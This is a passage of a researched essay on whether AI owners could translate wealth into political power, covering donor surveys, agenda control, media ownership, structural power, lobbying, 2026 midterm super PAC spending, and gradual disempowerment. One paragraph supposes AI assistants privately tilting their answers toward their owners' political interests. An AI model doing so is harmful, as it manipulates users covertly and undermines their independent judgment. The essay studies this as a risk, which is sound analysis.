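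The calculation is weaker because it combines answers to two different sets of questions. If the Chicago survey asked more about issues that divide rich and poor, the true limit for Gilens's policies could be higher. The small survey that Gilens and Page cited gave a slightly higher figure, 0.91, but even a correlation that high allows sharp conflict on a few issues, such as taxes on capital.

Most people in the Chicago survey were also far from being billionaires. Those with more than $40 million, roughly the top tenth of one percent at the time, seemed even more conservative, but there were too few of them to be sure.

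### What technology founders want

The people who gain most from AI may not share the views of rich people in Chicago. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, argue that each industry attracts people with particular values, so the effect of rich people's influence depends on which rich people have it. In February 2017 they surveyed founders and chief executives from a random sample of technology companies. They received 691 replies, a 16% response rate, and analysed those from US citizens and residents, most of whom were millionaires.

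These entrepreneurs were well to the left of most rich Americans on taxes and benefits. Eighty-three percent supported higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year, and 82% favoured universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. But 82% also thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted unions to have less influence, compared with only 18% of Democratic donors. The table shows which of four statements each group found closest to its own view.

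| Preferred policy | Technology entrepreneurs | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the general public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate tightly and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Redistribute without tight regulation | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Regulate tightly without redistributing | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

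Self-interest does not fully explain the entrepreneurs' dislike of regulation. While 93% of them thought it fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, 96% thought it fair for florists to raise prices on holidays, which most Democrats and Republicans considered unfair. Computer science students at Stanford University, who had not yet founded companies, also supported regulation less than biology students there did.

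Owners of AI companies who hold these views might accept generous payments to people who lose their jobs, while opposing unions and rules that would give those people any power over companies. Most people could then live comfortably but have no way to force a change in policy.

Their support for redistribution may also be weaker than it looks. Much of a founder's fortune is in shares, and a tax on high incomes barely affects those until the founder sells them. California's Proposition 40 would have taxed the shares themselves. Besides Google's Sergey Brin, the donors who opposed it included the venture capitalist John Doerr and the investor Peter Thiel, according to Fortune (2026). A few billionaires are not a representative sample, and someone can consistently support one tax and oppose another. Still, their opposition is a reason not to use the survey to predict how AI owners would respond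 to a tax on their wealth.

Newer surveys don't fill the gap. Patriotic Millionaires' *Nearly 80 percent of millionaires think super rich buy political influence* (2026) reports a poll of 3,900 people in G20 countries with more than $1 million in assets besides their homes. Of these, 65% supported higher taxes on "the very richest" and 17% opposed them. But Patriotic Millionaires, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for such taxes. Most people with $1 million would also expect someone richer to pay them. In a January poll by YouGov (2026), most ordinary Americans also wanted billionaires to pay more tax.

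An essay in American Affairs disputes the common belief that the technology industry has moved to the right since 2017, but part of its evidence is Broockman and colleagues' survey, which dates from 2017 and so cannot show what has happened since. Political donations give an indirect and incomplete view of what AI companies' employees want. Staff at Google DeepMind gave at least $320,000 to federal races in 2025 and 2026, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, but $250,000 of that came from one engineer, who gave it to a group that favours AI regulation. Employees may also want quite different things from what the companies' owners want.

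### Keeping proposals off the agenda

The very rich can get some of what they want before a proposal reaches a vote, through *agenda control*, the power to decide which problems a government considers. Suppose that the majority wants 100 changes, and the very rich accept 50 of them and oppose the other 50. Congress takes up 40 of the changes that the rich accept and 10 of those they oppose, then adopts 30% of each group. The majority gets 12 of the changes that the rich accept and 3 of those they oppose. A researcher who studied only the proposals that Congress took up would find the same adoption rate for both groups and conclude that opposition from the rich made no difference.

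Gilens's use of polls only partly avoids this problem, because pollsters would rarely ask about a proposal that nobody prominent had raised.

Congress turned to the budget deficit soon after the 2008 financial crisis, although unemployment was still high. Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2016) argue in *The power of economic interests and the congressional economic policy agenda* that organised interests help produce such shifts. Members of Congress need campaign money and lobbyists' help, and to get them they have to show which problems they care about, for example by giving speeches. Because time for speeches is limited, a member who talks about the deficit has less time for unemployment. Poorer people's problems can therefore drop off the agenda even if no donor wants to suppress them.

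To test this, Enns and colleagues measured how often members mentioned various economic problems in speeches to Congress between 1995 and 2012. They used *difference-in-differences*, which compares changes in the speeches of members whose funding changed with changes in other members' speeches over the same period. This removes the effects of lasting differences between members, such as a long-held ideology, and of events that affected all of Congress, such as a recession. Members who came to rely more on wealthy interests for funding later talked more about those interests' priorities. *Hijacking the Agenda*, a later book by the same team (Witko, Morgan and colleagues), reports the same pattern in more than 20 years of speeches.

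Donors might still be responding to members' views rather than influencing what they say. A representative who becomes worried about the deficit may attract money from people who share that worry, and then give more speeches about it as the worry grows. Difference-in-differences cannot rule this out, because the representative's views changed during the period. Enns and colleagues also argue that speeches help determine which laws Congress considers, but their test does not measure whether the speeches affected policy.

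Taxes on AI companies have reached the political agenda, as Senator Kelly's proposal and the California vote show, so owners evidently can't block every idea they dislike. They may have more success in keeping policies they favor on the agenda. A possible example is *preemption*, a federal law that would stop US states from regulating AI. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), an advocacy group, surveyed voters about preemption in June, September and November 2025 and found overwhelming opposition in both parties each time. In January 2026 the group still described a "new urgency" in Washington to pass federal AI legislation. This would be agenda control if the AI companies had created the urgency, but politicians may have had their own reasons, such as competition with China or the cost of 50 sets of rules.

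AI could make it easier for its owners to control the political agenda because they know things that legislators don't. A company that sees which tasks its customers are automating may learn about job losses long before they appear in official statistics, and it can choose whether to publish what it knows. AI also helps people outside the industry, since a small campaign group can now draft a competent bill in minutes. But Congress would have no more time to debate the extra bills, so legislators' attention would become more valuable.

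### Owning newspapers, platforms and assistants

Media owners can get the policy they want by changing what the majority wants, as the billionaires may have done in California's tax vote.

Readers can protect themselves from a newspaper they consider biased by no longer buying it or by discounting what it prints. An owner who cares more about influence than profit can overcome the first defence by making the paper good and cheap. The American casino billionaire Sheldon Adelson did this in Israel, where he launched *Israel Hayom* in July 2007. The free daily favoured Benjamin Netanyahu, then the opposition leader, and his Likud party. It lost about $27 million a year, but by 2015 it was reaching 40% of the population, more than any other paper. Its slant was well known, but 55% of left-leaning Israelis said they read it at least once a week.

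*Media Ownership as Political Investment* (Grossman, Margalit and Mitts, 2020) tracked the readership of the newspaper *Israel Hayom* and election results in towns across Israel over eight years. It compared each town with itself over time, so lasting differences between towns could not produce the result. In the later elections, when a town's readership rose by 10 percentage points, the vote share of right-wing parties rose by about 2.6 points. The Israeli media magazine *The Seventh Eye* describes the overall effect as at least two extra seats for the right in three elections. Two seats can matter a great deal in Israel's 120-seat parliament, because small parties often decide who governs.

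The newspaper may have gained readers fastest in towns that were already moving to the right, so Grossman and colleagues also predicted its growth from how many people in each town had read its rivals before the launch. They got similar results. This method works only if towns with many readers of the rival papers would otherwise have followed the same political path as the rest, which nobody can verify. Grossman, Margalit and Mitts later reported in *Media Ownership as a Political Investment* that the Journal of Politics had replicated their analysis. The replication gives more confidence in the calculations, but it didn't test the finding in another country.

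Elsewhere, the evidence is mixed. Some of the studies that Grossman and colleagues review from established democracies found that biased media had little or no effect on voting. *Israel Hayom* may have been unusually effective because it was free and well made. Rich investors are still willing to lose money on media. A group led by the Israeli technology entrepreneur Assaf Rappaport is buying 75% of the television station Channel 13 through a nonprofit foundation, but JNS's *Israeli left ecstatic as high-tech group acquires ‘Channel 13,’ but impact doubtful* reports doubts that the purchase will have much effect.

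Platform owners can also mobilise people who already agree with them. In 2012 Google, Wikipedia and other websites asked visitors to contact Congress about the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill that would have made websites liable for copyright violations. Broockman and colleagues recount that support for the bill in Congress then collapsed. This was partly a victory for public opinion, because many users opposed the bill as the companies did. But if the owners had favoured a bill that their users disliked, they could have stayed silent about it.

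AI assistants could give their owners more influence than newspapers do. Anyone can pick up *Israel Hayom*, a free right-wing Israeli paper, and see its front page, but an assistant gives each person a different answer in private. If it mentioned the risks of a tax slightly more often than the benefits, users and rival companies might not notice. People who depend on an assistant for their work may also keep using it when they dislike its politics, much as left-leaning Israelis read *Israel Hayom* for its other content.

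Commercial pressure works against this, since a company that wants customers from both parties has reason to avoid offending either. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in a 2026 Harris poll, AI companies that Republicans and Democrats felt similarly about generally had better reputations. This is only a correlation, and Adelson's example shows that a rich enough owner can ignore such pressure. Users can also compare different assistants' answers, but this protects them only as long as several companies with different interests offer good assistants.

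### When governments fear losing investment

*Structural power* is influence that businesses have without campaigning for it. In 1977 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position because politicians depend on private companies for the growth and jobs that get them re-elected. Politicians therefore avoid policies that might scare investors away, even if no investor has complained.

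For example, a state is considering a tax that would raise $2 billion but might drive away a large company, which would cost the state $5 billion. The tax is worth having if the chance of the company leaving is below 40%. If the governor thinks the chance is 50% and drops the tax, the company gets what it wants without doing anything, even if it would never have left. Structural power therefore depends on what governments believe about owners' behaviour as much as on the behaviour itself.

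Rich people sometimes move to avoid taxes. The best evidence comes from the economists Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson, who studied the 400 richest Americans. Before 2001, a federal tax credit meant that a very rich person's estate owed about the same total tax in every state. After Congress phased out the credit, estates owed more in states that had their own estate tax. The number of the 400 richest living in those states fell by 35% compared with other states. Because the tax change came from federal law, the states' own economic problems are unlikely to explain the drop. Even so, Moretti and Wilson estimated that most states would collect more from having an estate tax than they would lose from departures.

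California's proposed tax had a similar effect before anyone voted on it. Fortune reports that Thiel officially cut ties with the state in 2025 and that Brin has reduced his official and financial ties there. But moving a legal residence is much easier than moving a company. If an owner becomes a resident of Florida or Texas while the engineers stay in San Francisco, California loses a taxpayer but few jobs.

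Many threats to leave come to nothing. The Nation (2026), a left-wing magazine, wrote in May that rich New Yorkers' threats to leave under Mayor Zohran Mamdani had so far proved empty. He had been in office for less than six months, which is a short time to judge. The rich could also have structural power even if none of them left, because they might have stayed after the city dropped a tax for fear of losing them.

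Enns and colleagues raise two objections to Lindblom's theory. If governments automatically protected investors, companies would have little reason to spend so much on lobbying and donations, and Congress would rarely debate poverty or inequality. These objections show that structural power has limits, but not that it is weak. A company may lobby, for instance, to convince politicians that it would leave. The theory also allows for business pushing policy to the left, as when technology companies pressed North Carolina in 2016 to repeal a law that stopped transgender people from using the bathroom that matched their gender identity.

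AI's effect on this kind of power depends partly on how easily owners can move their capital. Before a company builds a data centre, it can invite several states to compete for it. Once the building and its power lines are in place, the company can't move them, so the state can raise taxes with less risk of driving it away. But this advantage fades quickly because the chips wear out or become obsolete. If they lose 30% of their value a year, the estimate Trammell and Patel cite, they keep only about a third of it after three years. The owner then has to decide where to install the next ones. Companies can also send some computing work to other sites well before then.

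Data centres employ few people, so a threat to close one should worry a governor less than a threat to close a car factory. Owners of AI would therefore have less power over governments through jobs and more through the taxes they pay and the services they supply.

Those services create a newer form of dependence. If a government relies on one company's model to process benefits, audit taxes or plan military operations, the company could do serious damage by withdrawing it. A dispute in 2026 tested this power. Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Instead of giving way, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products immediately, The Washington Times reports.

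The government could give that order because other companies sold similar models. With a single supplier, it would have had to choose between accepting the company's terms and doing without the technology. The company's terms would have restrained the state, but another owner could use the same position to demand lower taxes. Goldstein and Salib's evidence on competition suggests that governments will usually be able to replace a model. They may find it much harder to replace a supplier of chips or cloud computing, because fewer companies compete in those markets.

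## What campaign money and lobbying buy

Owners can influence a government through investment, jobs and the media without giving politicians anything, but many also spend money on campaigns and lobbying. This money might buy meetings with officials, election results, votes in the legislature, or the wording of laws and rules. A donor can get one of these without the others. For example, a senator might have lunch with the founder of an AI company, vote against the founder's bill, and later agree to change a definition in another bill. That change could be worth more to the company than the vote.

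### Meetings with officials

The evidence is clearest for access. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a liberal advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. Those due to attend were all constituents who had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only a randomly chosen set of offices about the donations. Of the offices told only that the visitors were constituents, 2.4% offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5% of those told that the visitors were donors.

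Those percentages correspond to about 3 offices out of 127 and 8 out of 64, so the true ratio could be well above or below five to one. Most donors still didn't get to see anyone that senior. The experiment also ended with the offer of a meeting, so it didn't measure whether the visitors changed anyone's mind.

Companies evidently think access is worth paying for. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. They still knew as much about policy, so their clients had probably been paying for the connection.

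### Election results

Candidates with more money usually win, partly because donors prefer to back likely winners. To separate the effect of spending from this preference, Levitt's *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994) compared House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. An extra $100,000 of spending (in 1990 dollars) gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote.

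Experiments have found similar results. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on people's choice of candidate. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer. But campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help voters choose. California's vote on taxing billionaires was a ballot measure, so the billionaires' spending against it may have been more effective than the same amount spent on candidates.

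### Votes in the legislature

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) points out that if money could reliably buy legislators' votes, companies ought to spend far more of it. Candidates, parties and interest groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 federal elections, while the government spent about $2 trillion a year. Legal limits don't explain the gap, because companies and other groups give to candidates through political action committees, and only about 4% of those committees' donations were close to the maximum.

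Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that most campaign donations are more like giving to a charity or supporting a football team than making an investment. Individuals gave most of the money, usually in small amounts. They also reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to make legislators less likely to vote as the donor wanted. Legislators' party, beliefs and constituents explained far more about how they voted.

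The puzzle remains even with super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) puts the amount raised for the 2026 elections at more than $16 billion, a record. That is only about 0.2% of a year's federal spending.

Donations may matter more on issues that few voters follow, such as whether to let banks merge with securities firms. *Can Special Interests Buy Congressional Votes?* (Stratmann, 2002) compared how the same House members voted on this question in 1991 and 1998. Members who received an extra $10,000 from banks were about eight percentage points more likely to vote the way banks wanted. But banks may also have given more to members who were already changing their minds.

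A company could also benefit in ways that recorded votes don't show. *Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) therefore examined share prices. If politicians repay their donors, a company should be worth more if a candidate it supported narrowly wins than if the candidate narrowly loses. The paper tested this in close elections for Congress, governorships and state legislatures, and tracked how share prices moved as the odds in Senate races changed. It found no evidence that the average company gained materially from its candidates' victories.

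This is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary corporate donations are hugely profitable bribes, but it can't rule out smaller favours. A $500 million favour would raise the value of a $1 trillion company by 0.05%. That increase is hard to detect among daily share price movements, but the favour would repay almost any donation. Companies that give to both candidates also have less to lose when one of them is defeated.

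Interest groups that donate little could also influence politicians by threatening to fund their opponents, as Chamon and Kaplan argue in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013). If the politician gives in, the group never has to spend the money, so nothing appears in the records. This makes total spending a poor measure of influence, and the problem matters more now that super PACs can threaten to spend millions on a single race.

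### The wording of laws and rules

Lobbying, or paying people to persuade officials directly, often concerns details few voters would notice. In 2013 the New York Times reported that Citigroup's recommendations accounted for more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House bill to loosen a rule on banks' derivatives trading. Congress passed a similar change the next year as part of a large spending bill.

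Some estimates of the return on lobbying are very high. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) examined a 2004 law that let companies bring foreign profits back to the United States at a low tax rate. The 93 companies in the study had spent $283 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion in tax, or about $220 for every dollar spent. This ratio doesn't show how much another dollar of lobbying would have saved, because companies with large foreign profits had the most to gain and so lobbied hardest, and companies that hadn't lobbied could use the tax break too. A study of a successful campaign also leaves out the failed ones.

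*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) covers all the federal energy legislation that one Congress considered, including proposals that failed. It models rival companies lobbying for and against each policy, and estimates that lobbying had a very small effect on the chance of adoption but an average return of over 130%.

Lobbying can be very profitable on average even if it rarely changes policy, because the stakes are so high. Suppose a company spends $1 million lobbying for a rule that would be worth $460 million to it, and this raises the chance of adoption by half a percentage point. The expected gain is $2.3 million, a return of 130%, but a political scientist studying the rule would almost certainly conclude that the lobbying had made no difference.

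Companies can also make their views look more widely shared. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) found that nonprofits became more likely to comment on a proposed federal rule soon after receiving a donation from a company that commented on it, and that their comments resembled the company's. When both commented, the agency's explanation of the final rule was closer to the company's comment. Some of those nonprofits may have already agreed with their donors, but the officials reading the comments had no easy way to know about the donations.

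### A hundred times the money

AI could make some owners a hundred times richer, but it doesn't follow that they would have a hundred times as much influence. Economists often model a political contest by assuming that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the money:

chance of winning = own spending / (own spending + opponents' spending)

If opponents spend $10 million, a donor who also spends $10 million has a 50% chance of winning. A donor who spends $1 billion has a 99% chance, so spending 100 times as much less than doubles the chance. The formula exaggerates the power of money in general elections, where party loyalty decides most votes, so the real returns to spending probably diminish faster. Heavy spending can also attract rival donors or become an issue in the campaign.

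The same formula gives a very different result for someone who starts with little. If opponents again spend $10 million, increasing spending from $100,000 to $10 million raises the chance of winning from 1% to 50%. A rich donor can also spread money over more contests. With $1 billion, they could match $10 million from opponents in each of 100 contests and expect to win 50. Influence would then grow almost in proportion to wealth until the donor ran out of contests worth entering.

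Only a few dozen races for Congress are close, but the United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, and federal agencies issue thousands of rules a year. Opponents often spend nothing to influence these legislators or rules. Primaries are also cheap to influence because only about a fifth of eligible voters usually take part. In a safe district, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. A much richer class of owners would therefore gain more from contests that get little attention than from famous Senate races.

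### The 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI companies' owners and staff spent heavily to influence AI policy. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that a new network of super PACs, Leading the Future, had $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. The network wanted light rules and a single national framework that would override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

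A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Its donors included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the network, on the condition that the money not go to elections.

The figures in the table come from PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which adds up federal filings to 11 November.

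| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending for or against candidates | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |
| Part of this spent on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15.0 million for |
| General-election spending in decided races | $6.8 million | $1.1 million |
| Share of that spending on the winning side | 69% | 77% |

Most of the money went to primaries. Sledge counted $50.7 million spent on primaries by the two networks, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, in New York's 12th congressional district. The later filings show a total of $23.2 million spent on Bores. He had written an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, as a state legislator, and Leading the Future wanted to keep him out of Congress.

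Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, but this was not a clear victory for Leading the Future, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). His defeat also doesn't show that money is useless in primaries. Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, which in the simple contest formula would have given Bores a 65% chance of winning, and a candidate with that chance loses about one time in three. Many other things affected the vote, and nobody knows how he would have done if neither network had spent anything.

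Both networks then became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Data centres had become so unpopular that voters later rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, Stan reports. Most of the networks' advertisements didn't mention AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026).

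The industry's largest spending on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future backed the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Estimates of the industry's spending on Graham vary. Stan gives $4.8 million from two super PACs, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff. PaidForPolitics lists $2.3 million from one committee, $2.5 million less than Stan. If that $2.5 million all went to the general election, the share of Leading the Future's money that backed winners falls from 69% to about 50%.

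Even an accurate win rate would be weak evidence of influence, because a group can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network and the model for the AI industry's networks, boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. It spent about half of its $154.5 million supporting losing candidates.

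The national result also distorts the figures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Groups that mostly backed Republicans therefore lost almost everywhere. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, SLF PAC, which supports Republican Senate candidates, spent $345 million in decided races, with 3% of it backing winners. Its Democratic counterpart, WinSenate, spent $282 million, with 100% backing winners. Democratic advertisements were surely not 30 times as persuasive. Similarly, Graham might have lost by more without the AI industry's help.

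Crypto money probably did not decide the 2024 Senate race in Ohio, though Fairshake took credit when the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning, and he won. If the spending had decided the first race, it should have had a good chance of deciding the second. A simpler explanation for both results is that Republicans had a good year in Ohio in 2024 but not in 2026.

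Owners of AI spent more than the roughly $79 million that AI super PACs and smaller groups spent across 68 seats. Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, was by far the largest donor of the midterms. He gave more than $400 million, mostly for reasons that had little to do with AI policy. His America PAC spent $86.7 million in decided general-election races, and about 1% of that backed winners. For someone worth $400 billion, $400 million is a thousandth of their wealth, so losing it would be no reason to stop donating.

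Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on candidates who hardly needed it, but the winners of safe seats may still remember who helped them. The spending makes more sense as payment for access than as an attempt to change who won, and the experimental evidence that money has influence is strongest for access. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the industry may simply want "a few friends in Congress", since a few well-placed members can be enough to stop a bill.

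### Whether legislators changed their minds about state AI laws

Preemption of state AI laws is a good test of whether the spending changed legislators' behaviour, because it was Leading the Future's main goal and voters opposed it in the Institute for Family Studies surveys.

Congress came closest to passing it before the network existed. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill of more than a thousand pages. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the ban was in it. In July the Senate voted separately on the ban and removed it, 99 to 1. The proposal did far better when few people were paying attention to it, which fits the evidence that lobbying works best on obscure provisions.

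Leading the Future launched the following month. By November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again looking for a way to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt failed too, and in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC, which has fought every federal move towards preemption since then, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*).

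The order may have had more to do with access to the president than with elections to Congress. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump. But the administration had other reasons to want preemption, and MAGA Inc. had many other donors. The committee spent $471.2 million in 2026, according to its *FEC Form 3X* (2026), so the Brockmans' gift was a small part of its funds.

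The best evidence that some legislators had changed their position came in June 2026, when Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But it would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, so it was a compromise rather than simply what Leading the Future had asked for. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

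The draft was published before Bores lost, so his defeat can't have led to it. But the threat of campaign spending like that against him could have influenced it, since everyone in Congress had known about the network's $100 million for months. Suppose a representative thinks that opposing preemption carries a 2% risk of becoming a target, and that being a target would lower the chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Opposing preemption would then lower that chance by an average of 0.4 percentage points. A representative who cared about AI, or whose voters did, would ignore that, but it might sway one who had no opinion on the matter.

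The threat looks weaker after November. White argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage came from legislators' fear of them, and the losses have reduced that fear. Candidates have also learned that attacking AI companies can win votes, and Sledge noticed several competing in the general election to seem the stronger supporter of AI regulation. In this case, the spending may have reduced the industry's influence by drawing attention to an issue the industry would have preferred to settle quietly. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard with tougher oversight.

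None of this shows what legislators would have done without the money. A better test would check whether votes, speeches and amendments on AI diverged after August 2025 between members the networks supported or threatened and similar members they ignored. Votes alone would not be enough, because the industry might gain most from a bill that never leaves committee.

Meanwhile, the companies have been spending more on lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. The older technology companies still spend more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million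 in the third quarter. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, compared with $3.5 million for Anthropic and $2.2 million for OpenAI, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

The companies don't all lobby for the same thing. Public First's $26.8 million shows that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Divisions among owners give the public some protection, because each side has a reason to expose what the other is doing. The public has much less protection on questions where owners agree, which could include a tax on AI profits.

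These sums are tiny compared with what the companies stand to gain or lose. If preemption were worth $10 billion to the three companies in POGO's count, their $37 million would pay for itself if it raised the chance of passage by even 0.4 percentage points. They could afford to spend many times more, and may have held back so far only because they expect additional spending to achieve little.

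## What happens when governments need their citizens less

Policy could drift away from what most people want even if no AI owner donated to a campaign or hired a lobbyist. The fourth premise is that governments would have less reason to look after people they no longer needed.

### Taxes, soldiers and consent

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people keep their governments serving their interests both deliberately, such as by voting, and without trying, because governments depend on them. A government that needs engineers has a reason to build universities, and one that needs recruits has a reason to keep their families content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may matter more than voting, and that people underrate it because every state so far has depended on its citizens.

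They also think this dependence helped create political rights. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they trace public education and wider voting rights partly to states' need for skilled workers and motivated armies. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, invested in education under dictatorships and became democracies about two generations later. Dictators also need people to staff the police. Even an elected government would struggle to collect taxes if it had to force most people to pay.

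AI could weaken this dependence in several ways. If AI systems produce most of a country's output, the government may raise more money by helping AI companies grow than by educating children. Its security forces may also become more obedient. In February 1986, much of the Philippine army sided with protesters against President Ferdinand Marcos, who fled the country. A force of autonomous weapons would contain few people who could make that choice, and AI surveillance might let the police stop a protest before it formed. Human officials can also bend a rule that produces a cruel result, but rules written and applied by AI may become too complicated for most people to challenge.

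This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it. A country that keeps humans in charge of its defences may fear falling behind one that doesn't. Software also costs less than officials and can't be bribed. Public services may well improve. In the milder of the two futures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime falls and people still vote, but their votes change little.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that people have power because their government needs them. Enslaved people did much of the work that the economy of the American South depended on, and they had no political rights. A government's need for people gives them power only if they can withhold what it needs. Schools are ambiguous evidence for the same reason. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, who argues that many states built primary schools after violent unrest to teach obedience.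 The risk therefore depends on how far AI would replace things that people can refuse to supply.

### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people who lose economic power could use the state to get it back, because the connections between the economy, culture and the state can spread damage as easily as repair it. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its profits to influence politicians and public attitudes. A company that replaces its workers with AI has more money to persuade legislators and the public that this is a good thing, while the workers lose the wages that paid their union dues. If legislators respond by loosening the rules, it becomes easier to replace more workers.

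Some remedies would ease one part of the problem and worsen another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could afford to live again, but the government would no longer depend on their earnings, and they would rely on it for income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would give the state economic leverage over its citizens. Regulating culture carries a similar danger, because the power to protect people from manipulative AI media also gives a government more control over what they hear about it. That could make it harder for them to organise against further losses of power.

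Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong these connections are, and some effects run the other way, as the backlash against AI companies in the 2026 midterms showed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. But household spending is about 70% of US GDP, so mass unemployment without generous redistribution could cause a slump that reduces investment in AI. Voters might also stop the process while their votes still count.

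### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. They think governments and large companies care about ordinary people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. Technology companies, for example, give engineers free meals and do their laundry because the engineers could leave for a competitor. Once AI can do the work, the first reason disappears.

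The *rentier state* is a partial preview. It gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its citizens' work. Rentier states tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the *resource curse*. Drago and Laine argue that rulers of these states have little financial reason to build schools, because better-educated citizens would not produce more oil. They expect AI to have the same effect. Even if many parents still wanted human teachers for their children, that wouldn't give the government a reason to pay for them.

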